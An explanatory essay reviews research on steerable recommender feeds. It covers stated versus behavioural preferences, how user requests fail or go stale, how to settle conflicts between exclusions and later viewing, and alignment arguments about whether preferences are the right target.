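*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports that people conveyed their preferences to an AI system more accurately by making choices than by writing instructions, apparently because they found the preferences hard to put into words. They often didn't realise which method suited them, and many let the less accurate system act for them. The researchers left cases where people's words and choices diverge for future work, so the experiment shows that choices can express a preference more clearly than instructions, but not that choices should take priority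 when a person regrets them.

A stated preference is most useful when the content is tempting and the person can easily say what they want, as with "less political arguing". Behaviour is probably a better guide to which jokes they will find funny.

### Seven ways a request can fail

Requests are usually incomplete, as Carroll and colleagues assumed when they designed CTRL-Rec. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news topics that 698 people had listed as interests with the topics they clicked on. For 77% of them, the list included the topic they read most, but the figure would have been 62% with shuffled lists. On average, only 23% of the topics a person had either listed or clicked on were both listed and clicked on, compared with 16% for shuffled lists. A feed can fill such gaps by using behaviour or by asking questions, as the chatbot did with the sports fan who had forgotten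 to name any sports.

A request can also go out of date. Instagram keeps an interest that a user has added until the user changes it, even if the interest was painting and they gave it up after a month. The Compass trial didn't establish how often requests go out of date. An expiry date limits how long an outdated request affects the feed, but it also makes people repeat requests they still mean.

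People sometimes ask for what they wish they wanted. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes how one author chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. In the paper's model, each option has a lasting value and an immediate appeal, and people choose by a weighted mix of the two, for example 0.4 for lasting value and 0.6 for appeal.

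| Option | Lasting value | Appeal | Score when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game on their phone | 2 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Long documentary | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Good drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

If a service offers only the documentary this person requested, they play the game instead and get a value of 2. If it offers the drama, they watch it and get 6. Anwar and colleagues say their model suits Netflix better than a scrolling feed, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same thing. Aspirational requests don't always fail. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, fewer people chose the "ideal" article, but those who read one felt better off.

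People can be misinformed about what they ask for, like the Facebook users who wanted reliable news but misjudged which outlets were reliable. They can also be wrong about themselves. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that people often need experience to discover what they value, and that narrow experience can prevent this. Somebody who sees only bird videos with soothing narration can't find out whether they like the birds or the narration. A feed that follows requests very strictly would make such discoveries rarer, which is a reason to leave some room for posts users didn't ask for.

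Even someone who knows exactly what an angry post is like may not foresee how six weeks without any will affect them. The toxicity trial suggests this could happen, although nobody in it had asked for the filter. A satisfaction question asked right after the feed changes would miss the problem, so the platform would have to ask again weeks later.

A request may suit the user but harm other people. For example, ranking tweets by what users said they wanted did little to reduce attacks on their political opponents. Measuring users' preferences more accurately wouldn't protect those opponents. The platform needs a separate rule, such as the penalty for hostility that Milli and colleagues tried.

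Finally, software can interpret a request too literally. A Pilot user who asked for academic papers got a filter for the word "academic". That mistake is easy to spot if the system explains how it interpreted the request. The problem would be harder to notice if a feed stayed on topic but showed the most provocative posts. For example, someone who asked for birds might get mostly posts of eagles attacking lambs. This could happen with Meta's Shape Your Feed because it stores the matching posts with the highest predicted engagement, but the published tests didn't measure it.

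### When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

Suppose a user excludes betting videos in March and watches three of them in April. Trattner thinks the exclusion should hold for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Users should also be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others. A request for fewer disaster videos shouldn't remove a local newspaper the user follows or stop them from searching for its coverage.

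The model of the two selves supports this rule. If the impulsive self watched the betting videos, the deliberate self hasn't changed its mind. Wrongly keeping an exclusion also does less harm than wrongly lifting one. Someone who no longer wants to avoid a topic misses some videos until they lift the exclusion, whereas someone trying to stop gambling gets betting videos just when they are struggling. But people easily forget what they can't see, so a long exclusion should come with an occasional prompt to keep or lift it.

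The system should give behaviour more weight when a user has asked for *more* of something. If a user keeps skipping the painting lessons they asked for, showing fewer of them does little harm. Before dropping them altogether, the system could ask whether the user has lost interest in painting or just dislikes these lessons.

European law does little to settle when a feed should follow stated preferences. According to Trattner, the Digital Services Act requires the platforms it covers to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend that users' feedback have lasting effects on their feeds, but the guidelines are voluntary.

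Another approach is to judge by what brings people back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that both tempting and valuable sessions make people more likely to return, but that the effect of temptation fades faster. In their model, one session raises the rate of later visits by:

a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

Here t is the time since the session, a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of temptation and value, and b₁ and b₂ are the speeds at which their effects fade. Agarwal and colleagues mostly set b₁ to 4 and b₂ to 1 in their simulations. With those speeds, a very tempting session (a₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 0.1) would have these effects, if t is in days:

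| Time since session | Extra visits per day from temptation | Extra visits per day from value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| One day | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Two days | 0.001 | 0.014 |

Temptation causes four-fifths of the extra visits overall, so visit counts alone would mislead the platform. The later visits come mostly from value, and this difference in timing can be used to infer what the user finds worthwhile.

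Agarwal and colleagues tested this only on data they generated from the same model. One experiment used about a million simulated visits by a single user. A real person opening an app 20 times a day would need about 140 years to make that many visits, so a platform would have to pool data from many people. The method also fails when both effects fade at the same speed. The model leaves out long-term addiction, where people keep returning whatever the visits are like.

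Return visits have another weakness as a measure of what is good for people. Anwar and colleagues mention a student who is putting off studying for an exam and would be better off with no recommendations at all. A feed that helped this student would get fewer visits. Data on return visits could still help test a rule for conflicts. A platform could randomly assign users to have their exclusions last or fade, then compare how often the two groups return and what they say about the feed months later.

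### Whether preferences are the right target at all

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to both stated preferences and engagement as targets. The paper is about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, but its examples include recommenders that treat engagement as a sign of what people want. Carroll also led the work on CTRL-Rec.

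They argue that people's preferences come from deeper values and reasons, which a ranking of options doesn't capture. Preferences also change, not only as people learn more but also as they adapt to what is available, including addictive surroundings, or sometimes deliberately take up a new way of life. If a person wanted history videos last year and wants celebrity gossip now, neither preference is necessarily better informed, and an instruction to satisfy "the user's preferences" doesn't specify which one the system should follow.

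Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think matching preferences is good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose using the standards of a good human assistant, as agreed on by everyone with a stake. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain of what the person wants, leaves hard choices to them, can put their values above a hasty request, and won't help them harm others.

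A feed falls somewhere between these cases. Picking tonight's film is a lot like buying groceries, but a feed someone reads for hours every week can influence what they ask for next. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that we can't tell whether a system respects people or has shaped what they want by checking whether it satisfies their expressed preferences. This is a practical problem for steerable feeds, since some participants in Popowski and colleagues' interview study pasted the chatbot's suggestions into their answers. A platform that judged itself by the share of requests it fulfilled could also improve its score by suggesting topics it already had plenty of posts about.

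A platform could instead aim for what people would want if they were better informed and had thought it through. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but it doesn't help when a person's values have really changed. The platform also can't observe these better-informed wishes, so it would have to guess them.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for following individual preferences within limits that are the same for everyone, such as accuracy and safety. In a feed, the user would choose between birds and football, and a general rule would keep out abuse. This could prevent some of the harm to other people, but it wouldn't help a user whose harmless-looking request turns out to be bad for them.

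*Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, agrees that preferences are the wrong target. But it warns against negotiated standards, because people with harmful values would be among the negotiators. It proposes minimum standards that nobody can bargain away. For a feed, the platform would probably write those standards, and platforms have a financial interest in how long people stay. A user's explicit instructions are one of the few checks on that interest, which is a good reason to keep following those instructions in most cases, even if preferences aren't the ultimate goal.

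The two views would lead to different feeds if a user asked for no hostile posts and then, a month later, said in a survey that they felt lonelier. A feed designed only to match stated preferences would keep filtering. One held to the standards of a good assistant would notify the user that the filter might be part of the reason and give them the option of seeing their friends' arguments again.
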